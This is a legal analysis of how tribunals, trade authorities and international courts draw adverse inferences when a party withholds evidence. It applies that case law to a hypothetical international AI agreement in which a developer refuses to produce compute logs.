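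Jun treats the conditions as cumulative, so a tribunal may draw the inference only if all of them are met. Greenberg and Lautenschlager found the test consistent with the 33 ICC awards they studied, with variations from case to case. Some of the conditions are essential to the reasoning, and others protect the fairness of the procedure.

The duty of the party seeking an inference to produce all the supporting evidence available to it is mainly a matter of fairness. A refusal can be suspicious even if the requesting party has been lazy. But a party that holds back its own evidence invites the same suspicion, and without this duty a claimant with a weak case could make requests in the hope of a refusal. In three of the ICC instances, tribunals declined to infer anything from a witness's absence because the party seeking the inference had not tried to call the witness either. A finding body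 that followed this approach would have to collect shipping records and power data before it relied on a developer's silence.

A tribunal may draw an adverse inference only if the party accused of withholding a document has access to it, so the document must exist. In 2004 a tribunal sitting in Paris declined to draw an inference because the party seeking it could not show that the document had ever existed. Cases are harder to decide when a party says the documents have been lost. One company said that it had purged its e-mails when it replaced its computer hardware, and its employees offered to confirm this under oath. The tribunal drew the inference anyway, reasoning that companies do not normally discard files so soon. In a 2006 award, a party said that a fire had destroyed a ship's logbook, which its opponent expected to show that the ship ran aground under that party's command. The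 tribunal concluded that the logbook would also have contained evidence for the party that had lost it, and drew no inference for either side.

The document must also be logically connected to the inference, because that connection determines what the refusal is evidence of. One ICC tribunal would not consider an inference because the party seeking it had not said exactly which fact it wanted inferred. A non-ICC tribunal took a refusal into account "in a general way", and Greenberg and Lautenschlager could not tell which of its findings, if any, this had affected. *Al-Bahloul v Tajikistan*, which Duggal discusses, shows how a rival explanation can defeat an inference, although the case was not decided on withheld documents. The claimant wanted the tribunal to infer that an area contained proven oil and gas reserves because a large company had spent about $500 million exploring there. The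 tribunal refused, since a company may explore against poor odds if it hopes for a big enough find. By the same logic, a developer's refusal to produce its compute logs could support an inference about its computation, but hardly one about the pace of its research.

Whether prima facie evidence is necessary depends on what the term means. A sole arbitrator in a 2010 ICC award required evidence "sufficient to establish a fact in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". A party with that much evidence would never need an adverse inference. The buyer of the raw materials would have failed this test for the first six shipments. Greenberg and Lautenschlager therefore require only evidence that makes the alleged fact plausible. It is hard to justify dropping this weaker condition, because even a fairly telling refusal to produce documents cannot make a very improbable allegation probable.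 One tribunal refused to calculate damages from an adverse inference alone because it thought doing so would be "speculative and even arbitrary".

A warning protects the refusing party's right to be heard. It also makes the refusal better evidence, because a party that does not know its silence will count against it has less reason to speak. Authorities disagree on whether the warning must be an order. Greenberg and Lautenschlager cite Vera van Houtte's view that a tribunal may draw an inference only if a party has disobeyed an order. Article 9(6) is less strict, since it also covers a party that never objected to a request. Jun reports that the Paris Court of Appeal accepted in 2017 that arbitrators could draw an inference without a prior order, and Wolters Kluwer's *Will Adverse Inferences Help Make Document Production in International Arbitration More Efficient?* takes the same view where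 a party has no valid reason for withholding documents known to exist. In practice, an order seems to matter a great deal, since every inference in the ICC sample followed one.

McInerney reports that a panel proposed a shorter test, under which the inference must be reasonable, connect logically to the missing document, rest on more than suspicion, and agree with facts established by other means. This test keeps Sharpe's third condition and something like the weaker version of his fourth. It leaves out access and warning, but a tribunal that ignored access could draw an inference from a document that never existed, and a court could set aside an award if the tribunal gave no warning.

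### How much may a tribunal infer?

Australian courts have a more cautious rule, named after the 1959 case *Jones v Dunkel*. According to McInerney, it usually supports only the inference that the missing evidence would not have helped the party that failed to produce it. In the hypothetical, the finding body could assume under this rule that the logs do not support the company's signed statement, whereas Article 9(6) would let it assume that the logs are adverse to the company's interests. The Australian inference is easier to justify when a refusal has an innocent explanation, but it cannot prove a fact that the other evidence leaves unproven.

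| Rule | Consequence of a refusal |
|---|---|
| *Jones v Dunkel* (Australia) | The tribunal may infer that the evidence would not have helped the party |
| IBA Rules, Article 9(6) | The tribunal may infer that the document would be adverse to the party |
| ICSID Arbitration Rule 34(3), 2006 version | The tribunal takes "formal note" of the failure and of any reasons given |
| Prague Rules, Article 10 (2018) | The tribunal may draw an adverse inference about the party's case or an issue in it |

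ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, used the phrase "formal note" and did not mention inferences. Michael Polkinghorne and Charles Rosenberg, in a 2015 article on ICSID practice, traced the phrase to the Hague Convention of 1899, under which a tribunal took note of a refusal. Jun reports that commentators read it as permission to draw an adverse inference, and that one of them regards taking formal note and drawing an adverse inference as equivalent for all purposes. ICSID tribunals therefore rely on interpretation for a power that the IBA Rules state expressly. Duggal also derives the power from tribunals' general authority to weigh evidence, though he describes drawing an inference from a party's conduct as "extremely difficult".

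The Prague Rules, a rival set of soft-law rules, give tribunals the broadest power to draw adverse inferences. Jun warns that an inference about a party's whole case could be as devastating as a court's dismissal of a lawsuit, and that Article 10 applies to disobedience of any instruction, whether or not it concerns evidence. If an AI agreement copied this wording, a developer could in principle lose on both triggers for withholding a document relevant to only one.

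Arbitrators also disagree about whether an inference changes the burden of proof. The sole arbitrator in the 2010 award held that the burden may shift to the refusing party once its opponent has produced enough evidence. The Paris tribunal of 2004 thought that shifting it would "rarely, if ever, be appropriate". Greenberg and Lautenschlager think the two rulings differ less than they appear to, because the 2010 ruling concerned a single fact, while the 2004 ruling concerned the claim as a whole. Jun advises against any shift that might conflict with the parties' agreement, since it could give a national court grounds to refuse to enforce the award.

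Who has the authority to draw an adverse inference may matter as much as the inference's scope. One ICC tribunal held that only the arbitrators have this authority and that technical experts may not rely on adverse inferences in their opinions. Under Article 6(3) of the IBA Rules, a tribunal-appointed expert records any failure to cooperate and describes its effect on the issue, but leaves the conclusion to the tribunal. The hypothetical finding body is a panel of experts that also makes the decision, so the agreement would have to state whether the panel may go beyond its technical findings and draw adverse inferences.

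### How often do tribunals draw the inference?

The most detailed figures come from Greenberg and Lautenschlager, who examined 33 ICC awards from 2004 to 2010 in which a party had asked for an adverse inference, and counted 36 instances. Tribunals drew the inference in 12 of these, and it decided the outcome in seven of the 12. In 20 instances the tribunal said it could reach its conclusion without an inference. Requests based on missing documents succeeded more often than the rest, in 11 of 19 instances, and ten of those 11 concerned very specific documents. No tribunal established a fact solely because a witness was absent.

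The sample is old, small and limited to one institution. It leaves out cases where the threat of an inference persuaded a party to hand over the document, so it cannot measure how well the threat works. Later accounts by practitioners are nonetheless consistent with its findings. Almeida e Silva (2019) writes that parties often ask for inferences and that tribunals have been reluctant to draw them, at least openly. The general view on McInerney's 2024 panel was that such inferences rarely have a material effect on the result, although a party that ignores requests may lose credibility.

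One award in the study, from a trade secrets dispute, illustrates this reluctance. A company accused a competitor of unlawfully using its know-how. The competitor did not call the crucial witness, who had worked for the company before joining the competitor and could have said whether the competitor had developed a material independently or learned of it through him. The tribunal declined to draw an adverse inference but found it "probable" anyway that the witness had used commercial secrets, and gave no substantial reasons. It added that it would have drawn the inference if it had been in any doubt. Greenberg and Lautenschlager criticise the award for avoiding the issue. A finding body that did the same could order a halt without the developer ever learning how much its refusal to produce evidence had counted.

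Greenberg and Lautenschlager argue that tribunals weaken the deterrent when they avoid inferences, because parties stop fearing the consequences of a refusal. Jun agrees that regular use would remove the advantage of withholding evidence, and regards the inference as a sanction. Greenberg and Lautenschlager maintain that it is indirect evidence, not a sanction, so it should go no further than the refusal justifies. *Some Normative Inferences about Inferences in International Arbitration* (2025) is more sceptical about deterrence. It argues that the logic is strongest when the only reasonable explanation for a refusal is that the evidence would have been adverse, and that procedural and evidentiary difficulties make it unrealistic to rely on inferences as a systematic incentive to produce documents.

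On that reasoning, a trade-secret refusal is a poor basis for an adverse inference, because the developer nearly always has another reasonable explanation for withholding the documents. But a permanent finding body would have an advantage over arbitrators appointed for a single dispute, because it would deal with the same few developers repeatedly. It could publish in advance how it would treat refusals and show by its decisions that it meant to follow that approach.

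## What happens when the company, not the government, refuses?

World Trade Organization (WTO) panels judge disputes between governments. If a government withholds evidence and the panel draws an adverse inference, as Annex V of the WTO's subsidies agreement expressly envisages, the inference counts against the government that refused. Under an AI agreement, the party that refuses and the party that bears the consequences would probably be different. In the hypothetical, a private company holds the compute logs, but its home state, which may never have seen them, signed the agreement and must order the halt.

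The finding body could still use the company's refusal as evidence without holding the state responsible for it. The state's duty to order a halt depends on whether the developer crossed a trigger, and the developer's conduct is relevant to that question regardless of who is legally responsible. Legal responsibility does matter to the separate allegation that the state broke the agreement because nobody produced the records.

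### Is the refusal an act of the state?

A private company's refusal usually doesn't count as the state's refusal. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, set out the accepted tests in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for its own organs, for bodies to which its law gives governmental powers, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not responsible for a private company merely because the company is registered there or the state owns shares in it. A developer's refusal on its lawyers' advice meets none of these tests, but a refusal on the defence ministry's instructions meets the last one.

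A state can also adopt private conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible on this ground in 1980, after Iran's leaders approved the militants' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran and decided to prolong it. By analogy, a government would probably adopt a developer's refusal if it declared the refusal to be national policy and turned inspectors away, but probably not if a minister only called the refusal understandable.

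Even if the refusal is the company's own, the state may have a duty of due diligence, meaning it must take reasonable steps to make private parties comply. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring a private company to mine the deep seabed must do its utmost to secure the company's compliance. The state must pass and enforce laws to that end, but it does not guarantee the result. Riskier activities require more diligence. The Chamber accepted that a company could therefore cause damage for which the state is not liable.

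An AI agreement that required only due diligence from states would have a similar gap. A state that had passed a disclosure law, ordered the company to comply and fined it for refusing would probably have done enough, even if the body making the finding still had no logs. A state with no such law would probably be in breach. The drafters could close the gap by obliging states to deliver the records, not just try to obtain them, but a state that failed to deliver them would then be in breach however hard it had tried.

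Enforcement at home would also make a refusal stronger evidence of a crossing. In the earlier example, 90% of developers that crossed would refuse, as would 60% of innocent ones, so a refusal raised the probability of a crossing from 20% to only about 27%. If heavy daily fines cut those rates to 80% and 30%, a refusal would raise it to 40%. These figures are invented, but fines should reduce refusals more among innocent companies, which have less to hide. A government that imposes no fines therefore leaves the finding body with weaker evidence against its own developer.

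### When the home state forbids disclosure

Some companies cannot comply with an order to produce evidence without breaking the law at home. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). During the Second World War, the United States seized assets worth more than $100 million that it believed belonged to the German chemical company IG Farben. Société Internationale, a Swiss holding company also known as Interhandel, sued in 1948 to recover them, claiming that it owned them and was neutral. The government suspected that Interhandel was a front for IG Farben and obtained an order for the records of a Swiss bank, Sturzenegger & Cie.

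Swiss law made it a crime to disclose the records. The Swiss Federal Attorney formally confiscated them, leaving them in the bank's possession but forbidding it to pass them on. Interhandel got waivers from the bank's customers and consent from the Swiss government for part of the material, and by 1956 it had obtained over 190,000 documents. The trial court's investigator found that the company had acted in good faith and had not colluded with the Swiss authorities, but the court dismissed the claim because the company had not produced all the records.

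The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal but did not excuse Interhandel from the order. The company controlled the records and was well placed to ask its own government to relax the law. But its fear of prosecution was a "weighty excuse", so the courts could not dismiss its whole case for a failure it could not help. The Court added that the trial judge might be justified in drawing unfavourable inferences about "particular events". Interhandel also had the burden of proving that it was not an enemy, so missing records could damage its case even without an inference.

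Two older American decisions help explain the result. In one, the Court had forbidden judges to strike out a defence as "mere punishment" for disobedience. In the other, it had allowed a default judgment against a company that refused to produce documents, presuming that the refusal amounted to admitting its defence had no merit. In *Rogers* the Court doubted that this presumption could hold where a party had tried to comply and failed, since a refusal that the law compels is weak evidence of what the records contain.

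*Rogers* interpreted rules for American courts and does not bind an international body. An AI agreement would also differ because the home state would be a party to it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not rely on its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A legislature is an organ of the state, so a secrecy law that stopped the developer from complying with the agreement would put the state in breach. The finding body would then be dealing with a government's refusal rather than a company's.

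How much such a law suggests about the logs depends on how it came to apply. A general trade-secrets statute that predates the agreement suggests almost nothing. If a government issued a decree for one company a week after the request, that would suggest it feared what the logs might show, although it might instead be protecting military secrets. The Supreme Court left a similar point open in *Rogers*, where the US government alleged that Interhandel had "deliberately courted" Swiss secrecy. The Court said this would matter greatly if the facts supported it. A developer would invite the same suspicion if it moved its logs to a country with strict secrecy laws after hearing of an inquiry.

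### How trade authorities deal with a silent exporter

National trade authorities already question foreign companies directly and have detailed rules for deciding a case when a company does not answer. The most developed rules concern dumping, which is selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, usually its price at home. If an authority finds that dumping has harmed its country's industry, it may impose a duty up to the dumping margin, the gap between the normal value and the export price. The Anti-Dumping Agreement, through which WTO members apply *GATT 1994 Article VI*, governs these investigations. The exporter's government takes part only as one of several "interested parties".

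Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement lets the investigating authority decide on the basis of "the facts available" if an interested party refuses access to necessary information, otherwise fails to provide it within a reasonable period, or significantly impedes the investigation. Article 12.7 of the Subsidies Agreement applies the same three grounds to investigations that lead to countervailing duties, which offset foreign subsidies. Annex II of the Anti-Dumping Agreement, reproduced in the WTO's index of its case law, adds detail about questionnaires and the facts an authority may use in place of missing information.

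1. Domestic producers apply to the authority with evidence of dumping, of harm and of a causal link between them. Bare assertions are not enough. The authority checks that enough of the industry supports the application, and notifies the exporter's government before opening the case.
2. The authority sends exporters a questionnaire that specifies in detail what it needs, and gives them at least 30 days to reply. It should also warn them that, if they do not answer in a reasonable time, it may use the facts available, including those in the domestic producers' application.
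3. An exporter may ask the authority to keep its answers confidential, for instance because they would give a competitor a significant advantage. If the exporter shows good cause, the authority may not disclose them without its permission.
4. The exporter also writes a non-confidential summary, detailed enough for the other parties to understand the substance. In exceptional cases it may instead explain why a summary is impossible. If the authority finds the request for confidentiality unwarranted, and the exporter will neither publish nor summarise the information, the authority may disregard it unless appropriate sources show that it is correct.
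5. Officials may visit the exporter to check its figures, but only if the company agrees and its government does not object.
6. If the authority rejects an answer, it should explain why and give the exporter a chance to respond. Any findings that it bases on secondary sources require "special circumspection". Where practicable, it should check those sources against independent ones, such as price lists and import statistics.
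7. Before the final decision, the authority informs the parties of the essential facts on which it will rely. It normally finishes within a year, and always within 18 months.

Article 6.5 removes much of the trade-secret objection, because the authority sees the confidential figures while rivals see only a summary. An exporter that still refuses must give some other reason, such as distrust of the officials. An AI developer could likewise submit its compute logs in confidence and publish a range for the total computation in each run. If the range extended above and below 10²⁶ FLOP, outsiders could not tell whether the run had exceeded that figure, but the finding body could check the logs.

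The authority can also fall back on the domestic producers' application, although they compete with the exporter and so have an interest in exaggerating. In an AI inquiry, the equivalent might be a complaint from a rival state, which the finding body would have the same reason to treat cautiously.

### What may replace the missing answers?

Article 6.8 does not specify which facts an authority should choose when it has several, or how hard an exporter must try to supply information before the authority may stop waiting for it. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels until it ran short of members in December 2019, settled much of this in a series of disputes.

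*US – Hot-Rolled Steel* (2001) concerned three Japanese steelmakers that the US Department of Commerce had investigated. Two of them, Nippon Steel and NKK, sold a small share of their steel by theoretical weight, which they calculated from its dimensions. Commerce asked them for a factor to convert these sales to actual weight, and neither supplied one by the deadline. Nippon Steel said it could not calculate the factor, then found the data at a plant away from its Tokyo headquarters and sent the factor 14 days before Commerce came to check its books. NKK sent an estimate nine days before its own inspection. Commerce rejected both as late, although it had already verified NKK's figure, and used facts that produced higher dumping margins.

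The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Commerce could not reject data solely because they had missed a deadline. Commerce had to consider whether the data had arrived within a reasonable period, based on factors such as how hard they were to obtain, how easily it could verify them and how many days late they were. Under the ruling, Commerce might still have been allowed to reject the data after doing so.

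The third company, Kawasaki Steel, was in much the same position as an AI developer whose cloud provider holds the logs. Commerce wanted the resale prices and costs of California Steel Industries, a joint venture half owned by Kawasaki. Kawasaki wrote to the venture five times over 13 weeks and met one of its representatives, but the venture refused to provide them. The venture had also joined the request for duties on Japanese steel, so it stood to benefit if Kawasaki failed. Commerce concluded that Kawasaki had not done its best, partly because it had not used its rights under the shareholders' agreement, and chose facts that significantly increased Kawasaki's margin.

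The Appellate Body disagreed. It held exporters to a high standard, requiring them to act to the best of their ability, but it described cooperation as a "two-way process". Kawasaki had repeatedly reported its difficulties, and Commerce had neither helped it nor asked the joint venture directly. On this reasoning, a finding body that lacks a developer's logs should ask the data-centre owner for them before it holds their absence against the developer.

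A later panel applied the same idea to Hyundai Steel, in Korea's case against the United States. According to the WTO's index, the panel found that Commerce had not addressed the reporting difficulties Hyundai repeatedly raised, and so had failed to specify in detail what it wanted. But the panel also held that an authority need not use data it cannot verify, even if the company has done its best. The body making the finding might therefore disregard an AI developer's rough internal estimate of its research speed, even if the developer offered it sincerely.

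The leading case on the choice of substitute facts is the WTO's *Mexico – Definitive Anti-Dumping Measures on Beef and Rice* (2005). Mexico's authority had used the facts available to calculate a margin for Producers Rice, an American company that had not exported rice to Mexico during the period under investigation. The panel found that this breached Article 6.8 and paragraph 7 of Annex II, which contains the duty of special circumspection, and the Appellate Body agreed. The Appellate Body also upheld a finding against a Mexican statute that required officials, without qualification, to apply the highest margin they could derive from the facts available. It held that an authority may use such facts only to replace missing information and must aim for an accurate result.

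The same dispute dealt with companies that had never received a questionnaire. Mavroidis and Sapir explain in *Mexico – Antidumping Measures on Rice* that Mexico took no particular steps to identify all the exporters. The panel thought that an authority could not remain entirely passive. *Comment: Mexico – Antidumping Measures on Rice* contrasts this with the view of the Appellate Body, which rejected a general duty to search for exporters. It also calls an anti-dumping case a hybrid between a lawsuit and an administrative proceeding. The Appellate Body still held that an authority could not use adverse facts against a company it had never asked for information. A finding body would likewise have no grounds to hold silence against a developer that had not received a request.

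*US – Carbon Steel (India)* (2014) extended these limits in a case about subsidies. The Appellate Body later relied on it in the WTO's *United States – Countervailing Measures on Supercalendered Paper from Canada* (2020) for the test that substitute facts must "reasonably replace" the missing information. The authority must use facts on its written record and may not base its decision on speculation. In the Indian case, the Appellate Body accepted that an authority may consider a company's failure to cooperate when choosing among the facts. But choosing adverse facts to punish the company would make the result inaccurate, and therefore unlawful. India still lost its challenge to the American statute on adverse inferences because it had not shown that the statute itself required unlawful decisions.

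Numbers make the boundary between replacing a fact and punishing a company easier to see. In the hypothetical, the finding body knows that 100,000 chips ran for 30 days, but not what share of their peak speed they reached. It could fill that gap with one of three substitutes. The speed figures are again invented.

| Substitute for the missing average speed | Estimated total | Likely treatment under the WTO limits, by analogy |
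|---|---|---|
| 36%, the average of comparable clusters | 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | A reasonable replacement, but it shows no crossing |
| 40%, from a former engineer's testimony | 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Reasonable if the body has tested the testimony against its other evidence |
| 100%, the theoretical maximum | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Speculation or punishment, since large clusters do not sustain their peak speed |

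The finding body could treat the refusal as a reason to prefer 40% to 36%, because a developer that had achieved 36% could have produced its logs in confidence and ended the inquiry. But the refusal does not support the 100% figure.

### The dispute over "adverse facts available"

Under American law, if Commerce finds that a company has not acted "to the best of its ability" to answer a request, it may draw an inference adverse to the company when it selects among the facts available to replace the missing information. American lawyers call this "adverse facts available". In *Hot-Rolled Steel*, the United States told the WTO's Appellate Body that Commerce assumes the missing information would have been adverse to the company that withheld it, an explanation that would fit any adverse inference. Japan had argued before the WTO panel that the Anti-Dumping Agreement did not permit adverse inferences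 at all. The Appellate Body did not decide whether an authority may consciously choose adverse facts.

The dispute over Canadian paper tested how far Commerce could go. In 2015 Commerce was investigating subsidies to makers of supercalendered paper, a glossy paper used in magazines and catalogues. It asked about the subsidies that American producers had complained of, and also whether the companies had received any "other forms of assistance". Both the Canadian government and Resolute, one of the companies, reported none. When officials examined Resolute's accounts, they found entries that Commerce thought the company should have disclosed.

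Commerce would not accept further information about what the entries were. It concluded, as adverse facts available, that each one met the three legal requirements for a subsidy on which it could impose duties: a government made a financial contribution, the company benefited, and the aid was specific, meaning it favoured certain companies or industries. For the size of the benefit, Commerce used rates from an unrelated investigation, although Resolute's ledger recorded the actual amounts.

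A WTO panel found in 2018 that Commerce had breached Article 12.7. It also ruled against Commerce's rate for producers it had not individually investigated, because Commerce had derived that rate largely from its adverse findings about Resolute. Two other Canadian companies, Irving and Catalyst, had therefore paid duties based largely on Resolute's omission. An AI agreement would face a similar risk if a finding body raised its estimates for a whole country's industry because one developer refused to provide evidence.

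The United States appealed on a wider point. Canada had used nine American decisions to show that Commerce had treated unreported assistance the same way since 2012. In February 2020 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that this unwritten practice broke the rules, for two reasons. First, Commerce did not check whether the missing information was "necessary" before it turned to the facts available. In earlier cases about Chinese solar cells, for example, it had not checked whether the unreported items had anything to do with subsidies for solar cells, though they included a tax deduction for employing disabled people and a government bonus for employees. Second, Commerce found subsidies without regard to any facts on the record. The Appellate Body held that an authority may not base its decision only on a company's procedural failures and what it infers from them.

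The decision did not ban all adverse inferences. Canada did not contest Commerce's right to ask the broad question, and the ruling does not cover companies that "significantly impede" an investigation, because Canada had not challenged that ground. One of the three Appellate Body members would not have decided the issue, because the United States had revoked the duties retroactively in July 2018, on the day the panel's report came out, and in his view no real dispute remained. He also thought the panel had defined Commerce's practice too vaguely. Korea had meanwhile challenged another alleged unwritten American measure on facts available. The United States replied, in a submission published by the USTR, its trade negotiating office, that Korea had failed to specify the measure.

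The Canadian ruling would affect the two AI triggers differently. For computation, a finding body could have chip counts, power data and perhaps a witness, and the developer's refusal could help it choose among them. For research speed, the record might contain only executives' public claims and the refusal itself. A body that followed the Appellate Body could not find that the pace of research had doubled just because the developer would not say whether it had.

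### The EU's rule for subsidised companies

Under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation of 2022, the European Commission investigates whether money that companies receive from foreign governments distorts competition in the EU. Article 16 allows the Commission to decide on the facts available if a company gives incomplete or misleading information, misses a deadline, refuses an inspection or otherwise obstructs the inquiry. The outcome may then be less favourable to the company than if it had cooperated, wording that closely follows Annex II.

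Article 16(3) goes further on one point. If a company does not supply the information needed to determine whether it benefited from a government's financial contribution, the Commission may treat it as having benefited. This assumption is much narrower than the one Commerce made about Resolute, because it covers only the benefit, and the Commission must still establish the contribution itself. An AI agreement could include a similar rule. If the finding body had shown that 100,000 advanced chips ran together for a month, and the developer would not disclose what they were doing, the agreement could allow the body to assume that they were training a single model. The body would still need evidence of how much computation the chips performed.

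The Regulation also applies when the foreign government does not cooperate, so a company may receive a worse result because of its government's silence. Article 12.7 of the Subsidies Agreement has the same effect, since it covers a refusal by an "interested Member", meaning a government, as well as by a company. Trade law therefore already accepts that one party's refusal can hurt another, though in the AI case the company's refusal would hurt its government. The trade rule is easier to justify because the company received the subsidy and would pay the duty. A home state that had to halt its developer's training would lose investment and perhaps a strategic advantage, even if it had pressed the developer to cooperate.

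The Commission has already dealt with a company that argued its home law forbade disclosure. In 2024 its officials inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded e-mails held on servers in China. Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection, arguing among other things that complying would force it to break Chinese law. The court's president refused in August 2024. Nuctech was in a weaker position than Interhandel because it was asking to be excused from an investigation of its own business in Europe, which the Commission could penalise directly. A finding body that could act only through the developer's home state would lack that leverage unless other parties to the agreement could restrict the developer's sales or chip supply.

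## What have international courts and arms inspectors concluded from refusals?

Sometimes a government itself holds the disputed evidence. Under an AI agreement, this would happen if the developer were a state laboratory or if ministers classified a company's logs. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has dealt with governments' refusals to produce evidence in two well-known cases. Article 49 of its Statute lets the judges call for any document and requires them to take "formal note" of a refusal, the phrase ICSID used in its arbitration rule. The Statute specifies no further consequence.

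### Naval orders and a minefield

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 officers and men died. Britain sought compensation, and Albania replied that the British squadron had violated its sovereignty by sailing through without permission. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide both claims, although each side had withheld information.

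Albania said the squadron was on a political mission and had orders to observe and report on Albania's coastal defences. A set of naval orders known as XCU might have settled the point. The commander of one damaged ship, the *Volage*, mentioned XCU in his report the next day, in the same passage where he said his crew had made the most of its chance to study the defences. The Court asked for the orders, but Britain's representative withheld them, citing naval secrecy, and British witnesses would not answer questions about them.

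In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice drew no conclusion from Britain's refusal to produce its naval orders beyond what "the actual events" supported. The Court had good evidence of those events. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and none of them opened fire when two of them hit mines. Britain's representative said the orders covered only what to do if shore batteries fired, as they had at two British cruisers in May 1946, and that this had not happened. By 14 votes to 2, the Court held that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

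The missing orders did little harm to the inquiry because the dispute was about how the ships had behaved, which witnesses could describe. Nobody outside the company can observe the total computation in a training run in the same way. The Court was also rather generous in mentioning the British account of a document that no judge had read. A fact-finding body that did the same would be taking the word of a developer's lawyers about what the developer's logs contain.

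Albania's own silence counted for much more. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, but the Court did not consider this enough to prove so grave a charge. As a fallback, Britain argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The judges held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove what the state knew or shift the burden of proof. But because the victim cannot collect evidence there, they allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

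The Court then relied on two sets of facts. Since May, Albania had watched the channel closely, demanded that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and fired on some of them. But when the British navy swept the minefield in November, Albania protested to the UN about the sweep without mentioning the mines. It never protested against whoever had laid them, and it ordered no judicial investigation. The Court found this hard to explain if Albania had not known about the minelaying, and thought it would make sense if Albania had known and wanted the circumstances kept secret.

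The other facts came from naval experts appointed by the Court. They calculated that laying the mines had taken between two and two and a half hours, partly within about 500 metres of the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, they had a blacked-out motor ship sail near a monastery where Albania had kept a look-out post. Observers at the monastery heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at up to about 1,900 metres. The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions by 11 votes to 5, because Albania had known of the mines and had not warned the ships.

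Judge Zoričić disagreed, arguing that Albania's government was new and inexperienced in international practice, so its attitude proved little. Some AI developers are also young organisations that might answer an inquiry clumsily whether or not they had crossed a threshold. Zoričić also doubted the ship test, because nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night. Still, the test did not depend on Albania's behaviour, which made the inference from its silence much safer. Similarly, a finding body could ask independent engineers to run a training job on similar chips and measure what share of peak speed the chips reached. This would show whether the threshold crossing alleged by the developer's critics was feasible, but not what the developer had done.

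### The blacked-out minutes

The International Court of Justice (2007) faced another refusal when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992–95. The case depended largely on how far the government in Belgrade had controlled the Bosnian Serb forces who did the killing. The minutes of the government's Supreme Defence Council, which oversaw the army, were likely to contain evidence of this. Bosnia had copies, but with passages blacked out because Serbia had classified them as a military secret and a matter of national security. Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full text. It also argued that, since Serbia would not produce it, Serbia should have to prove that it was not responsible for the Bosnian Serbs' acts.

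The Court refused both requests, observing that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, particularly from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In IWPR's news report *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, says the judges' stated reason for not ordering disclosure was that they had enough evidence to decide. The Court said only that it "has not failed to note" the suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions from the gaps, and it drew none. It required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had occurred and of who was responsible. It held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and to cooperate with the tribunal, but had not committed genocide or been an accomplice to it.

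In the *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007), the vice-president called the Court's reasoning "worse than its failure to act". Article 49 requires the Court to note the refusal, he wrote, but it had noted the applicant's suggestion instead. In his view, the Court should have ordered Serbia to produce the full minutes. If Serbia still refused, the Court should have shifted the burden of proof or allowed Bosnia the freer use of inference that it had allowed Britain in 1949. He thought the minutes could reasonably be expected to shed light on Serbia's intent and its link to the killers, the two hardest things to prove.

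His criticism of the Court's reason is persuasive. A party may have thousands of documents and still lack the few that bear on the disputed point, and Bosnia lost on the point that the minutes might have clarified. But the 1949 judgment supports only half of his remedy. It allowed freer inference but expressly held that a state's exclusive control does not shift the burden of proof. Even a freer inference would have had to leave no reasonable doubt, so it might not have changed the result.

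The Court never demanded the full minutes, so Serbia never disobeyed it and there was no formal refusal to note. Arbitrators applying the IBA Rules would have had the same difficulty, since Serbia had objected and nobody had ordered production. An AI finding body could make the Court's mistake by deciding that it need not order a developer to produce compute logs because it already had shipping records, even though those records don't show the average speed of the chips.

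### Secret files in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the states of the Council of Europe. Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges governments to help the Court investigate, and the Court's procedural rules allow it to draw whatever inferences it thinks appropriate when a party fails to produce evidence.

In *Imakayeva v. Russia* (2006), a Chechen woman complained that Russian forces had taken her son in December 2000 and her husband in June 2002. Witnesses had seen armed men seize the son near a checkpoint, and soldiers took the husband from the family home. Neither man returned. Russia withheld most of the investigation files, arguing among other things that they contained military information. The European Court of Human Rights held that this breached Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights and that it could draw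 inferences from the government's conduct. It found Russia responsible for both men's deaths, although neither body had been found.

Besides the refusal, the Court in that case had witness accounts of how the men disappeared, and it presumes that a state must explain what happened to people in its custody. The withheld files counted against Russia because they would naturally have contained an explanation, and Russia offered no convincing one. This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A government that has released a prisoner can usually prove it and has every reason to do so, so an innocent refusal is fairly unlikely. An innocent AI developer may refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

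A refusal can also breach the Convention without affecting the main complaint. In *Janowiec v. Russia* (2013), relatives of Polish prisoners shot by the Soviet secret police in the 1940 Katyń massacre complained that Russia had not investigated the killings properly. According to the legal database Lexploria, Russia would not give the Court its classified 2004 decision to close the investigation, and the Court held that this breached Article 38. But the Court also ruled that it had no power to examine the investigation itself, because the killings took place ten years before the Convention existed. An inference about the document therefore could not have helped the relatives with their main complaint.

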